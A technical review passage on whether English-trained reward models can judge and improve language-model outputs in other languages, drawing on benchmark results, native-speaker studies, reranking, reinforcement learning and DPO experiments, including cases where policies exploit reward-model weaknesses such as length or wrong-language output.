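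MM-Eval's safety pairs suggest that fluency has little effect on reward scores when it conflicts with helpfulness. Son and colleagues found the refusals in these pairs more fluent than the machine-translated harmful answers, but the reward model FsfairX still scored the harmful answer higher about 86% of the time.

The third apparent counterexample comes from the translation part of the multilingual RewardBench, which uses an existing dataset in which human translators rated five translations of each text on a scale from 1 to 6. Gureja and colleagues paired the best-rated translation with the worst to make the easy pairs, and used two of the remaining three for the hard pairs. The translations are between English and German and between English and Chinese, with 100 pairs for each combination of direction and difficulty. The table gives the average accuracy of four classifier reward models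 (Eurus, URM, BTRM and Tülu 2.5), with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Direction | Reward models, easy | GPT-4o, easy | Reward models, hard | GPT-4o, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 83.8 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Chinese to English | 90.5 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| English to German | 88.5 | 95.0 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| English to Chinese | 95.8 | 98.0 | 77.3 | 80.0 |

The reward models can clearly distinguish a good translation from a bad one. But the prompt includes the original text, and the worst of five translations often gets part of the meaning wrong, so a model can do well on the easy pairs by comparing meanings. Naturalness should matter more in the hard pairs, where both translations are of middling quality. On those pairs, the reward models averaged only 58.5% accuracy for translations into German.

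Poor judgement of German doesn't clearly explain the German score, because the same reward models got only 63.3% on hard pairs translated into English. With 100 pairs per model, the difference between the German and English scores could be due to chance. The models also did better on hard pairs translated into Chinese than on those from Chinese into English. These results show that reward models have trouble ranking translations that differ only slightly in quality, even in English. They are weak evidence of whether the models prefer natural German, because a single rating combines accuracy and style.

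### Studies with native speakers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look more directly at fluency, grammar and register (how formal or polite the language is). None of them tested an English-trained classifier reward model on pairs that differ only in these qualities, so they offer indirect evidence of what these models miss.

The largest of these datasets, *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), covers 47 language varieties, including European and South American Spanish. Native speakers rated 6,423 pairs of model-written answers from 1 to 5, judging each pair on one of four qualities: fluency (grammar and clarity), tone (whether an answer is helpful and engaging), localised tone (local expressions and manners) or localised factuality (local facts). The raters agreed closely with each other.

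Whitehouse and colleagues then compared eight LLM judges with the native speakers. They counted a judge as correct on a pair if its scores favored the same answer as the speakers' scores, or if both had a tie. The judges were correct on 37% to 45% of pairs when they scored one answer at a time, and on 50% to 59% when they saw both answers together. These figures are not comparable with the two-way accuracies elsewhere, because a tie is a third possible outcome, but even the best judge disagreed with the speakers on about four pairs in ten.

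The judges scored some qualities more accurately than others. The team measured agreement between the judges' scores and people's with macro-F1, which counts each of the five possible scores equally and has a maximum of 100. The small judge Qwen3-4B got 43.1 for tone, 32.8 for localised tone, 32.2 for fluency and 22.5 for localised factuality. Of these qualities, tone depends least on the particular language or place. Training on the native speakers' ratings improved scoring of fluency and localised tone but hardly helped with localised factuality.

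The team also trained a judge on only the English part of their data and tested it on all 47 varieties. It did worse than the untrained baseline, whereas training on all the languages raised Qwen3-4B's agreement with native speakers from 57.1% to 60.0%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether the ability to judge native-like quality carries over from English. But the data is split roughly equally among the varieties, with about 95 training pairs each, so English would have contributed a few hundred at most. The English-trained judge may have failed because it had too little data.

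LLM judges can also overstate how native-like an answer is. Whitehouse and colleagues used one of their judges to train a policy, then compared its answers with others across ten languages. Another judge preferred the trained policy's answers in 69.7% of comparisons, while native speakers preferred them in 55.7%. The judge scored the average improvement at 0.86 points out of 5, and native speakers scored it at 0.36. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges favour a caricature of native style.

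*LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Korean politeness levels directly, though again with LLM judges. It evaluated assistants for Korean cars. These assistants have to keep to the level the manufacturer chooses, and the judges checked whether each answer kept to *hae*, *haeyo* or *hapsyo*. They often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*, and their agreement with human annotators was 0.69 out of 1.

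The team fixed most of this with software that splits each answer into sentences, checks their endings, and fails the answer if any sentence is at the wrong level. Adding this check raised agreement to 0.94, but the gain varied greatly between judges. For answers that should have been in *hapsyo*, agreement rose by 0.52 for GPT-5-mini but only 0.09 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

These judges had written instructions to check the politeness level, with examples of right and wrong answers. An English-trained classifier reward model gets no such instructions, so it would probably do worse. A developer can test politeness separately, with a rule that checks verb endings. Unnatural phrasing is harder to catch with a rule because no short list of endings defines it.

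A reward model may also miss an error because its base model does not recognise it. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some with grammatical errors of a kind that English doesn't have, and language models had to say which sentences were correct. The best of more than 50 models had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.36, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most were close to guessing, and their usual mistake was to accept an ungrammatical sentence.

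The scores are low partly because the linguists kept the sentences that current models found hardest, so the scores don't show how often a model misses an ordinary mistake. They still give reason to doubt that the hidden states always contain the information a reward model would need. If that information is missing, changing the scoring weights alone will not help, and the base model has to learn more of the language.

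*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual training method can teach a reward model to recognize fluency when the training pairs differ in fluency. The researchers trained a classifier reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, starting from a model with extensive pretraining on Norwegian. Some pairs matched language learners' sentences with corrected versions, and others matched a clean Norwegian sentence with a copy that software had translated into English and back. The researchers compared the model's scores with the judgments of five native speakers. Where the speakers agreed on which of two answers was more fluent, the reward model agreed with them 85.5% of the time, while individual speakers agreed with the group's choice 83.2% of the time.

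Many of these comparisons were probably easy, since one of the three systems that produced the answers was much less fluent than the other two. The result still supports the argument about training pairs. The developers used the ordinary loss. They didn't need to collect new preference labels, because they could assume that a corrected sentence is better than the original.

The same study found that a policy can stay fluent even if the scorer ignores fluency. The team trained Norwegian policies with eight different LLM judges, whose instructions covered qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness but not fluency. The judges' own fluency scores in Norwegian ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, while the policies all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's was 0.067.

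Samuel and colleagues attribute this to the policies having been pretrained on Norwegian text and then trained only on their own answers, which were already fluent. Their method therefore depends on a policy that writes well before that training starts. A scorer that ignores phrasing would do little to improve a policy that starts with awkward Norwegian, and the same is likely true of an English-trained reward model.

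## Reranking and reinforcement learning with a reward model from another language

An English-trained reward model can improve a Spanish policy even if it misses awkward phrasing in Spanish, as long as the answers it scores highest are better on average. Wu and colleagues presented the main test of this at EMNLP in November 2024. They trained reward models in several languages and used each one to improve policies in all of those languages. People and LLM judges then compared the results with the original policies.

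### Summaries in six languages and dialogue in three

For summarisation, the team used Seahorse, a set of human-rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The base model was mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters. They trained the English reward model on 14,031 rated summaries and the others on about 8,000 each. For dialogue, the team started from a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and used 22,076 OpenAssistant pairs in English, 13,714 in Spanish and 2,627 in Russian.

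They tested every combination of reward-model language and policy language, 36 for summaries and nine for dialogue, with both best-of-n reranking (64 answers per prompt) and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning barely worked on the dialogue data in any language, with win rates between 47.5% and 54.5%, so the dialogue results below come from reranking.

The table gives win rates for reranked summaries, according to GPT-4 and a large PaLM 2 model.

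| Policy language | English reward model (PaLM 2) | Same-language reward model (PaLM 2) | English reward model (GPT-4) | Same-language reward model (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 56.4 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 49.0 |
| Spanish | 66.1 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| Russian | 70.7 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| Turkish | 67.2 | 60.4 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Vietnamese | 63.1 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 56.5 |

The English reward model beat the same-language one in all five other languages with both judges. Reward models from a different language did not do better in general. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the 30 combinations of two different languages had an average win rate of 58.8%, compared with 58.7% for the six same-language combinations. The Russian and Vietnamese reward models made German and English summaries slightly worse, with win rates of 46.5% to 48.2%.

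Under reinforcement learning, the English advantage shrank or disappeared. With GPT-4 as the judge, the five non-English policies had an average win rate of 58.4% when trained with the English reward model and 58.5% when trained with the same-language ones. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the English reward model still led, but by 3 points at most in the four languages where both figures are available. The order of the reward models also changed. The Vietnamese reward model had a win rate of 46.5% when it reranked German summaries and 63.9% when it trained the German policy.

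### What people thought of the results

Native or advanced speakers compared answers in English and Spanish. For summaries after reinforcement learning, they made 250 comparisons for each combination, and every reward model helped, with win rates from 58.7% to 66.2%. On Spanish summaries, the English reward model got 65.9% and the Spanish one 62.7%, a difference well within the margin of error of about 6 points. Reranking gave similar win rates in Spanish (61.2% to 69.0%) and less consistent ones in English (51.9% to 62.6%).

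The results for dialogue are much less clear.

| Language of the answers | Reward model | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | English | 65.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 62.4 | 56.6 | 56.4 |
| English | English | 62.9 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| English | Spanish | 59.1 | 50.7 | 71.4 |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, the largest dialogue gain came from reranking Spanish answers with the English reward model, but human raters found almost no gain. Each human figure comes from about 100 comparisons, so the margin of error is about 10 points and a real gain of several points is still possible. But this is the study's only human test of an English-trained reward model on open-ended chat in another language, and it didn't show a clear improvement. The human evidence for transfer is much stronger for summarization, where a good summary mostly has to match its source text.

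### Translated training data

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models on machine translations of the rated summaries, as Hong and colleagues did with preference pairs. When PaLM 2 judged the reranked summaries, the models trained on translations averaged 57.5% over the 30 language pairs, compared with 58.8% for the original reward model used directly.

The difference was larger than 1.3 points when the ratings were originally in English. An English reward model used directly averaged 64.7% in the other five languages, compared with 58.7% for reward models trained on translations of the English ratings. The English model did better in every language, by 2.7 points in Turkish and 10.0 in Vietnamese. For the other 25 language pairs, the average difference was only about 0.4 points, and for Russian ratings the translated versions did better. Developers starting from English ratings therefore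 have a good reason not to translate them, but this doesn't clearly hold for other source languages.

The policies in these comparisons were first trained on example summaries written in their own language. A developer may not have those either, so the team also tried translated examples. In Turkish, the win rate after reranking with the English reward model fell from 67.2% to 47.1%, which was worse than the policy trained on real Turkish examples.

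Translation errors were only part of the problem. When the team translated real Turkish examples into English and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the topics and style, the win rate was 61.7%. Much of the loss probably came from the English examples having a different mix of texts, with more short news summaries.

Reinforcement learning depended less on good examples. Afterward, the Turkish policy started from translated examples reached 59.6%, compared with 54.8% for the one started from real examples. The Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese policies also stayed above 50%, but the German one collapsed to 28.8%. The team attributes this to a lack of tuning for individual language pairs, which would have been very expensive.

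Combining two source languages didn't help. A reward model trained on German and English ratings together was within about a point of the English-only model in all six languages.

### Why a foreign reward model might do better

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on Turkish ratings can be a worse guide for a Turkish policy than an English one because of over-optimisation. For example, if the summaries Turkish raters liked happened to contain a particular connecting word, the Turkish reward model may learn to reward the word itself. A Turkish policy can then raise its score by using that word more often, without summarising any better. An English reward model has its own quirks, but they concern English words, which a Turkish policy rarely writes.

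The team offers three pieces of evidence, none of them strong. Foreign reward models beat same-language ones much less often when the judge is the target-language reward model than when it is GPT-4 or PaLM 2. The team thinks this judge shares the quirks and rewards them. For reranking, however, the result is almost guaranteed, because if a reward model picks its highest-scoring answer from 64 and also grades the results, no other model can pick a higher-scoring answer from the same 64.

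The hypothesis also predicts the weaker results from translated training data, because a reward model trained on Turkish translations could pick up Turkish quirks. But the team acknowledges that translation errors would produce the same result.

In the third test, the team looked directly for word-level quirks by fitting a linear regression to predict each reward score from the words in the text, ignoring their order. A good fit means that the reward model behaves much like a list of words that raise or lower the score. The regression explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models scored text in their own language and 63% when they scored text in another.

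The gap is in the right direction but too small to explain much. The 63% also counts against the hypothesis, because it means simple word counts predict the scores almost as well in a foreign language. This makes sense if a multilingual base model gives a word and its translation similar hidden states. A higher reward for "however" could then carry over to its Turkish translation, along with everything else that transfers.

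The win rates also fit a simpler explanation, that the English reward model had more and possibly better training data. If the language mismatch itself helped, Spanish or German reward models should have had the same advantage in other languages. But non-English reward models used in another language beat the same-language model in only 12 of 25 combinations, while the English one did so in all five of its combinations. English had about 60% more rated summaries than any other language, and Wu and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have been better. In dialogue, the English reward model's biggest lead over a same-language one was in Russian (59.6% to 52.5%), where it had been trained on eight times as many pairs as the Russian model.

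The hypothesis could still be right for some languages, since the Russian policy did better with any of the five foreign reward models than with the Russian one. A proper test would need to give every language the same number of equally reliable ratings and then increase the optimisation pressure. If the hypothesis is right, same-language reward models should fall further behind as the pressure grows.

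### What failed to predict success

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to predict which reward model would help in a new language, and none worked.

In summarisation, a reward model's accuracy on rated answers in the target language was only weakly related to its win rate. For each policy language, the team ranked the reward models by accuracy and by win rate, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.1, which means that the two rankings put about 55% of pairs in the same order. In Turkish, the same-language reward model had an accuracy of 73.2% and the English one 66.5%, yet reranking with the English one gave better summaries.

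The way the team measured accuracy may explain part of this. The summarisation reward models learned from yes-or-no ratings of single summaries, so their accuracy is the share of scores on the correct side of a fixed cut-off. If a reward model scores all Turkish summaries a little too low, some good ones fall below the cut-off and accuracy drops, but the order of the summaries, which is all that reranking uses, stays the same.

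The dialogue results support this explanation. There the team measured accuracy on pairs of answers in the same language, so a constant offset cancels.

| Reward model | Accuracy, English | Win rate, English | Accuracy, Spanish | Win rate, Spanish | Accuracy, Russian | Win rate, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.4 | 62.9 | 68.4 | 65.0 | 76.3 | 59.6 |
| Spanish | 65.4 | 59.1 | 67.8 | 62.4 | 77.0 | 57.6 |
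| Russian | 56.6 | 53.4 | 63.5 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 52.5 |

Accuracy and PaLM 2's win rates rank two reward models in the same order in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is the English and Spanish models in Russian, whose accuracies differ by one pair out of 135. There are only three reward models, and the Russian one had so little training data that any sensible measure would rank it last. Still, accuracy on pairs may be a better guide than the figure of 0.1 suggests.

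Neither kind of accuracy was high. The team compared the dialogue models with a rule that always picks the longer answer or always the shorter one, whichever worked better on the training pairs. The rule was right on 66.1% of pairs in English, 68.1% in Spanish and 71.1% in Russian. On Spanish pairs, the English reward model beat this rule by 0.3 points, or about two pairs out of 699.

The reward models made the same choice as the length rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected by chance from two unrelated scorers with those accuracies. They therefore relied partly on length, or on something that goes with it. This may partly explain why people saw so little improvement in the Spanish dialogue, since picking answers by length is unlikely to please them much. For summaries, the English model did better than the length rule in all six languages, by 3 to 11 points.

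Properties of the languages didn't help either:

- **Amount of pretraining text:** Russian is second only to English in mT5's training text, but the Russian reward model was the worst source for reranking.
- **Language family:** under reinforcement learning, Vietnamese was the best source for English, although the two are unrelated.
- **Grammar and sounds:** the team tested 123 features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of how languages differ. Four were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests, fewer than the six or so that chance alone would produce, and none were afterwards.

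Script may matter, since Russian is the only one of the six languages not written in Latin letters, but one language can't establish that.

### How far the policies moved

Wu and colleagues also checked whether policies that moved further from their starting point did better or worse. They measured the distance with KL divergence, the quantity that the drift penalty in reinforcement learning limits. It is 0 when the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-n, it can't exceed

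$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 3.2 for 64 answers. The team found no clear relation between distance and win rate, and concluded that it saw no over-optimisation.

That conclusion does not fit well with the idea that same-language reward models lose because of over-optimisation. The Vietnamese policy trained with the Vietnamese reward model moved furthest, to 4.37, so it had the most opportunity to exploit quirks in the reward model. GPT-4 still preferred its summaries 61.6% of the time, although PaLM 2 preferred them only 53.6% of the time.

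Most of the other policies moved too little to tell. Only four of the 36 went beyond a distance of 3.2, all of them Vietnamese. The Russian policies hardly moved, with distances between 0.01 and 0.15. This probably explains why GPT-4 gave them win rates of only 50.0% to 52.5% after reinforcement learning, when reranking with the English model had reached 70.2%. Training lasted 3,000 steps, and the policy stayed frozen for the first 2,000. These experiments show that mild optimisation against a reward model from another language is mostly safe, but they don't test heavy optimisation.

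### The best-of-32 test in MM-Eval

Son and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 32 answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave to each olympiad-level mathematics question. Reward models' scores on MM-Eval predicted how well they picked, while their scores on RewardBench and its translated version did not. The study used only reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters so that size wouldn't drive the result.

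The relation was statistically significant (R² of 0.848, p = 0.0265), but with only five reward models, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99, so the true relation could be weak or nearly perfect.

It is also not obvious why MM-Eval's overall score should predict mathematical judgment, since it is a plain average of five parts and only one is mathematics. The five reward models in the benchmark's main results, which appear to be the same five, differ most on safety, where they score from 14% to 82%. Without the safety part, FsfairX would rise from third to first and Skywork's model would drop from first to third. The ranking that matched the mathematics results therefore depends heavily on whether a model prefers refusals to harmful answers.

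A safer way to choose a reward model than comparing published accuracy figures is to rerank a few hundred answers in the target language with each candidate and ask speakers of that language which results they prefer.

### One reward model for 23 languages

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) extended reinforcement learning to 23 languages with a single reward model. The policy was Aya 23 8B, an open multilingual model with no previous preference training. The reward model came from Cohere and scored 88.2% on the English RewardBench. Cohere may have trained it on preferences in several languages, so the study tests how well one reward model works across many languages but does not isolate the effect of English preferences.

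In the training method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the update for each answer depends on the difference between its score and the other's. If both answers are in the same language, the reward model's offset for that language cancels. The team translated English prompts into the other 22 languages and varied how many languages the training covered. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained policies' answers with the original Aya model's, and the results were averaged over all 23 languages. Ties are possible, so the margin between wins and losses is more informative than the win rate.

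| Training prompts | Wins | Losses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English only | 46.4 | 38.9 | 7.5 |
| 50,000 across 5 languages | 54.4 | 35.8 | 18.6 |
| 50,000 across 23 languages | 54.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 |
| 230,000 across 23 languages | 53.4 | 37.0 | 16.4 |

Training on English prompts alone improved the policy in the 22 other languages by a margin of 7.3 points. This differs from the transfer in Wu and colleagues' work because the reward model scored only English answers, and the policy's improvement extended to other languages. Training on five languages raised the margin in the 18 languages left out of training to 19.4 points. Going from five languages to 23 added nothing in open-ended writing but helped with summaries.

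Increasing the number of prompts to 230,000 didn't help either. Performance in that run dropped significantly after half a pass through the data, whereas every other run was at its best at the end of two passes. Dang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, reasoning that reward models probably have more exploitable errors in languages with less data, and that this run gave the policy more prompts in each of those languages.

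A simpler explanation is the amount of training. The shorter runs made two passes through 50,000 prompts, or 100,000 in total, and the long run started to get worse about halfway through its 230,000, or after about 115,000. The shorter runs might have got worse too if they had continued. The likely cause is too much optimisation against an imperfect reward model, but the result doesn't show that less common languages were to blame. The team also didn't report how the reward scores changed while quality fell. Rising scores would have been direct evidence of over-optimisation.

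The reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time on average across the 23 languages, and 84.4% of the time in Turkish. But the test compared answers from Cohere's Command, which is mainly an English model, with answers from the more multilingual Command R+. In the team's training data, Command's answers were translated from English, and the reward model rated the translated answer worse 91% of the time. Agreement on such uneven pairs is weak evidence of how well the reward model can rank a policy's answers late in training, when they are all of similar quality.

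### Policies that switch language

Wu and colleagues' hypothesis assumes that a Turkish policy rarely writes English words and so can't exploit a reward model that gives them high scores. Rarity gives little protection when a training method amplifies whatever scores well. Even without training, if 2% of a policy's answers have some flaw that raises their score, there is about a 73% chance that at least one of 64 answers has it.

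*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows how reinforcement learning can amplify such a flaw. The paper trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual model, to translate between about 100 languages. The reward came from MetricX, a model that estimates the quality of a translation from its source sentence, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). MetricX was trained on human ratings of translations rather than preference pairs, but it plays the same role as a reward model and has a similar weakness. Its scores reflect meaning well but depend little on which language the translation is in. When the request was for Chinese, MetricX gave near-perfect scores to a good Korean translation (−2.36) and to an English paraphrase of the English source (−3.08).

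The share of the policy's translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% after training with MetricX alone. The translations also shrank to an average of 40 tokens, compared with 62 in the human references.

The same could happen with an English-trained reward model. Its English preference pairs probably contain few answers in the wrong language, so it may not have learned to penalise them. The offset between languages also stops cancelling when a policy occasionally switches language, and if the other language scores higher, training pushes the policy towards it. Nobody has reported this with an English-trained reward model, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues report how often their policies answered in the right language.

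Translations in the wrong language are fairly easy to fix. Liu and colleagues ran a language detector on each translation and gave the minimum score of −25 to any in the wrong language, which cut their share to 3.96%. The translations then became too long, at 79 tokens, because MetricX didn't penalise additions much either. Adding a score for matching words between source and translation brought the length back to 65 tokens. People preferred the final policy's translations to the original model's in 51% of comparisons from English to Kannada and rated them equal in 39%.

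*Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, reports a milder form of the problem. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code often led to answers in mixed languages. Mistral translated a tenth of the English problems into six languages and added a reward based on a language classifier applied to the problem, the reasoning and the answer. The model then followed the user's language with little mixing, even in languages outside those six, and kept its reasoning performance.

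How a developer combines the language check with the main reward also matters. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) compares two ways of doing it for mathematics, where $C$ is correctness and $\ell$ measures whether the answer is in the right language:

$$r_{\text{add}} = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell \qquad\qquad r_{\text{gate}} = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

With the added version, a wrong answer in the right language still earns 0.3, and during training 63.1% of the positive reward for language went to wrong answers. With the gated version, a wrong answer earns nothing, so that share was zero. Accuracy on competition problems was 5.0% during the added phase and 17.2% during the gated phase, but the gated phase continued from the same policy, so the extra training could explain some of the gain. Liu and colleagues' minimum score works as a gate in the opposite direction, since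 a translation in the wrong language earns nothing for its quality.

### Length and fluency over longer training

A policy can also exploit length. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) ran several rounds of DPO, using as the reward the log-ratio of the probabilities that a trained policy and a reference model gave an answer. When the reference was the previous round's policy, the reward could drift towards the policy's own habits, including long answers. Using the original model as the reference in every round shortened answers by about 5% and raised the length-corrected win rate in every language. Penalising length directly had a similar benefit, but slightly lowered the uncorrected win rate in every language except French. A judge that prefers long answers can therefore make a policy seem to have improved when it has only learned to write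 more.

Fluency has suffered less, at least in the one study where native speakers checked it closely. Samuel and colleagues first trained a Norwegian policy on 1,000 English conversations so that it would learn to answer requests, then used reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge graded them using an English reference answer. Five native speakers compared the fluency of this policy's answers with those of a policy trained on answers translated into Norwegian, and preferred the reinforcement-learning policy in 67.5% of comparisons.

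The judge was Mistral Nemo 12B, which is not fluent in Norwegian. The team chose it partly to rule out the possibility that the policy was picking up its fluency from the judge. The prompts were machine translations, but during reinforcement learning the policy learned only from its own answers, not from translated ones. A developer could use an English-trained reward model in the same way. But whether the policy stays fluent depends on the drift penalty and the length of training, and the Norwegian study didn't train its policy to the point where quality began to fall, as it did in Dang and colleagues' long run.

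## Building preference pairs with an English-trained reward model

Instead of scoring a policy's answers throughout reinforcement learning, a developer can run the reward model once to build a fixed set of preference pairs, then train the policy on them with DPO. The steps are:

1. Translate English prompts into the target language.
2. Have the policy write several answers to each prompt in that language.
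3. Score every answer with the English-trained reward model.
4. Keep a high-scoring answer as the chosen one and a low-scoring answer as the rejected one.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

The policy writes all the answers itself, so the training data needs no translated answers and no human labels.

The scores don't enter the DPO loss, so the reward model only has to order answers correctly within the target language. A constant offset in the scores doesn't change which answers score highest and lowest.

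Choosing extremes also makes the procedure less sensitive to scoring errors, because a reward model that often misorders similar answers may still order very different ones correctly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of four answers are about 2.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two answers picked at random.

### Best and worst of four answers

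Hong and colleagues used this procedure to test whether their English-trained reward models could improve a policy. They took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public English preference dataset, and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For each prompt, they generated four answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained that model on the best- and worst-scoring answers, separately for each language. For comparison, they did the same with the reward models trained on translated preferences.

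GPT-4o judged the policies' answers to 805 translated requests against answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The English-trained reward model raised the win rate in all four languages. It did better than the target-language reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied with it in Chinese. The tie is consistent with the mixed accuracy results in Chinese.

The paper's introduction reports an average gain of 9.5% across the four languages, but its results section reports a gain of up to 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. The two figures can't both be in percentage points, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The 9.5% may be a relative increase, which would be only 3.8 points for a policy that started with a 40% win rate. Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it is safer to assume a gain of 9.3 points in Spanish and no more than that in the other languages.

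The paper doesn't mention a correction for answer length either, so some of the gain could come from longer answers.

### A top answer and a moderately bad one

Zhang and colleagues generated far more answers per prompt and changed the rule for choosing the rejected answer. They took 20,000 English prompts, mostly about coding, reasoning, chat and mathematics, and machine-translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two policies, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, each wrote 64 answers per prompt, or 1.28 million per language. The English-trained Skywork reward model scored all the answers.

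The chosen answer is the one with the highest score. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt:

$$y_c = \arg\max_{y} R(x, y), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_{y} \big|R(x, y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\big|$$

Here $R(x, y)$ is the reward score, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for prompt $x$. Suppose a policy writes 20 answers with these scores:

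12, 10, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 1, 0, −4, −10

The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the target score for the rejected answer is 5 − 2 × 5 = −5. The closest score is −4, so the pair consists of the answers that scored 12 and −4. Hong and colleagues' rule would instead have rejected the answer that scored −10.

The idea comes from earlier work in English, which found that training worked better when the rejected answer was clearly worse than the chosen one but not the worst available. An answer that scores −10 may be gibberish that the policy almost never writes, so learning to avoid it would help little.

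Adding 3 to every score moves the target from −5 to −2, and the rule still picks the same two answers. Doubling every score doesn't change the pair either. So the rule can still work in a language where scores are higher overall or more spread out. But an uneven distortion of the scores could change which low answer is closest to the target, even if the answers stay in the right order.

If the scores of 64 answers are normally distributed, only one or two would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the rule would usually skip just those. Some rejected answers are still very bad. For an English question about a drain plug, the rejected answer near the target was about self-driving vehicles.

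### Little change on tests with fixed answers

Zhang and colleagues first tested the policies on EuroEval, a set of 32 datasets covering skills such as reading comprehension, factual knowledge and grammar. They compared DPO with supervised training on either the translated example answers or the policy's own highest-scoring answers. The table shows the average change in points across English and the six other languages, after training on one language at a time or on all seven together.

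| Training data | EuroLLM-9B, one language | EuroLLM-9B, all seven | aya-3B, one language | aya-3B, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated example answers | −3.1 | −6.3 | −4.9 | −7.5 |
| Highest-scoring own answers | −0.8 | 0.0 | −6.1 | −7.4 |
| Preference pairs, with DPO | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

DPO clearly did less damage than supervised training, but it improved the scores very little. Some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights and was 40 times higher for supervised training. Zhang and colleagues chose these settings after trying several, so a lower rate might not have given better results overall.

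According to the paper's text, DPO improved aya-3B in 11 of 14 settings, but the results table shows improvements in only seven, none larger than 0.6 points. DPO improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings.

A single dataset can also change these averages a lot. EuroLLM-9B's largest gain, 3.6 points in Italian, came mostly from one knowledge test, where its score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. After the same kind of training in Spanish, the score on another knowledge test fell from 63.4 to 53.1. Gains of half a point are hard to interpret when scores on individual tests change this much.

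EuroLLM-9B also improved slightly in three languages left out of the training data, by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish.

### Larger gains in open-ended writing

The second test, m-ArenaHard, has 498 requests per language for code, creative writing and mathematics. Two LLM judges compared each DPO-trained policy with the same policy before training. The table gives length-corrected win rates for these policies, which were trained on all seven languages together.

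| Language | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen3.6 judge | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral judge | aya-3B, Qwen3.6 judge | aya-3B, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
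| Average | 56.2 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 51.8 |

The evidence for EuroLLM-9B is fairly good, since both judges preferred the trained policy in every language. The result for aya-3B depends heavily on the judge. Magistral is less accurate than Qwen3.6, scoring 78.9% on the translated RewardBench against 90.8%. Lower accuracy pulls win rates towards 50%, which should shrink both policies' leads by a similar proportion. But EuroLLM-9B's average lead fell by about a third, from 6.2 points with Qwen3.6 to 4.2 with Magistral, while aya-3B's fell by more than four fifths, from 11.0 to 1.8.

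The Qwen judge may also share preferences with the Skywork reward model, because Skywork's base model is an earlier Qwen model. This would raise the judge's win rates for both policies, so it doesn't explain the difference between them either. Human raters could have shown which judge was more accurate, but the study didn't use any.

The trained policies were still far behind Google's Gemma 3 12B. Before training, EuroLLM-9B won 10% to 17% of comparisons with it. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, training raised the win rate by at most 4.9 points (in Dutch) and lowered it in Italian.

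### Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh

Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM-9B separately in four languages with less data. The judges preferred the DPO-trained policy to the original in all four, with the largest gains in Galician and Welsh and the smallest in Irish. DPO beat both kinds of supervised training. It narrowed the gap with Gemma 3 12B in Galician and Maltese.

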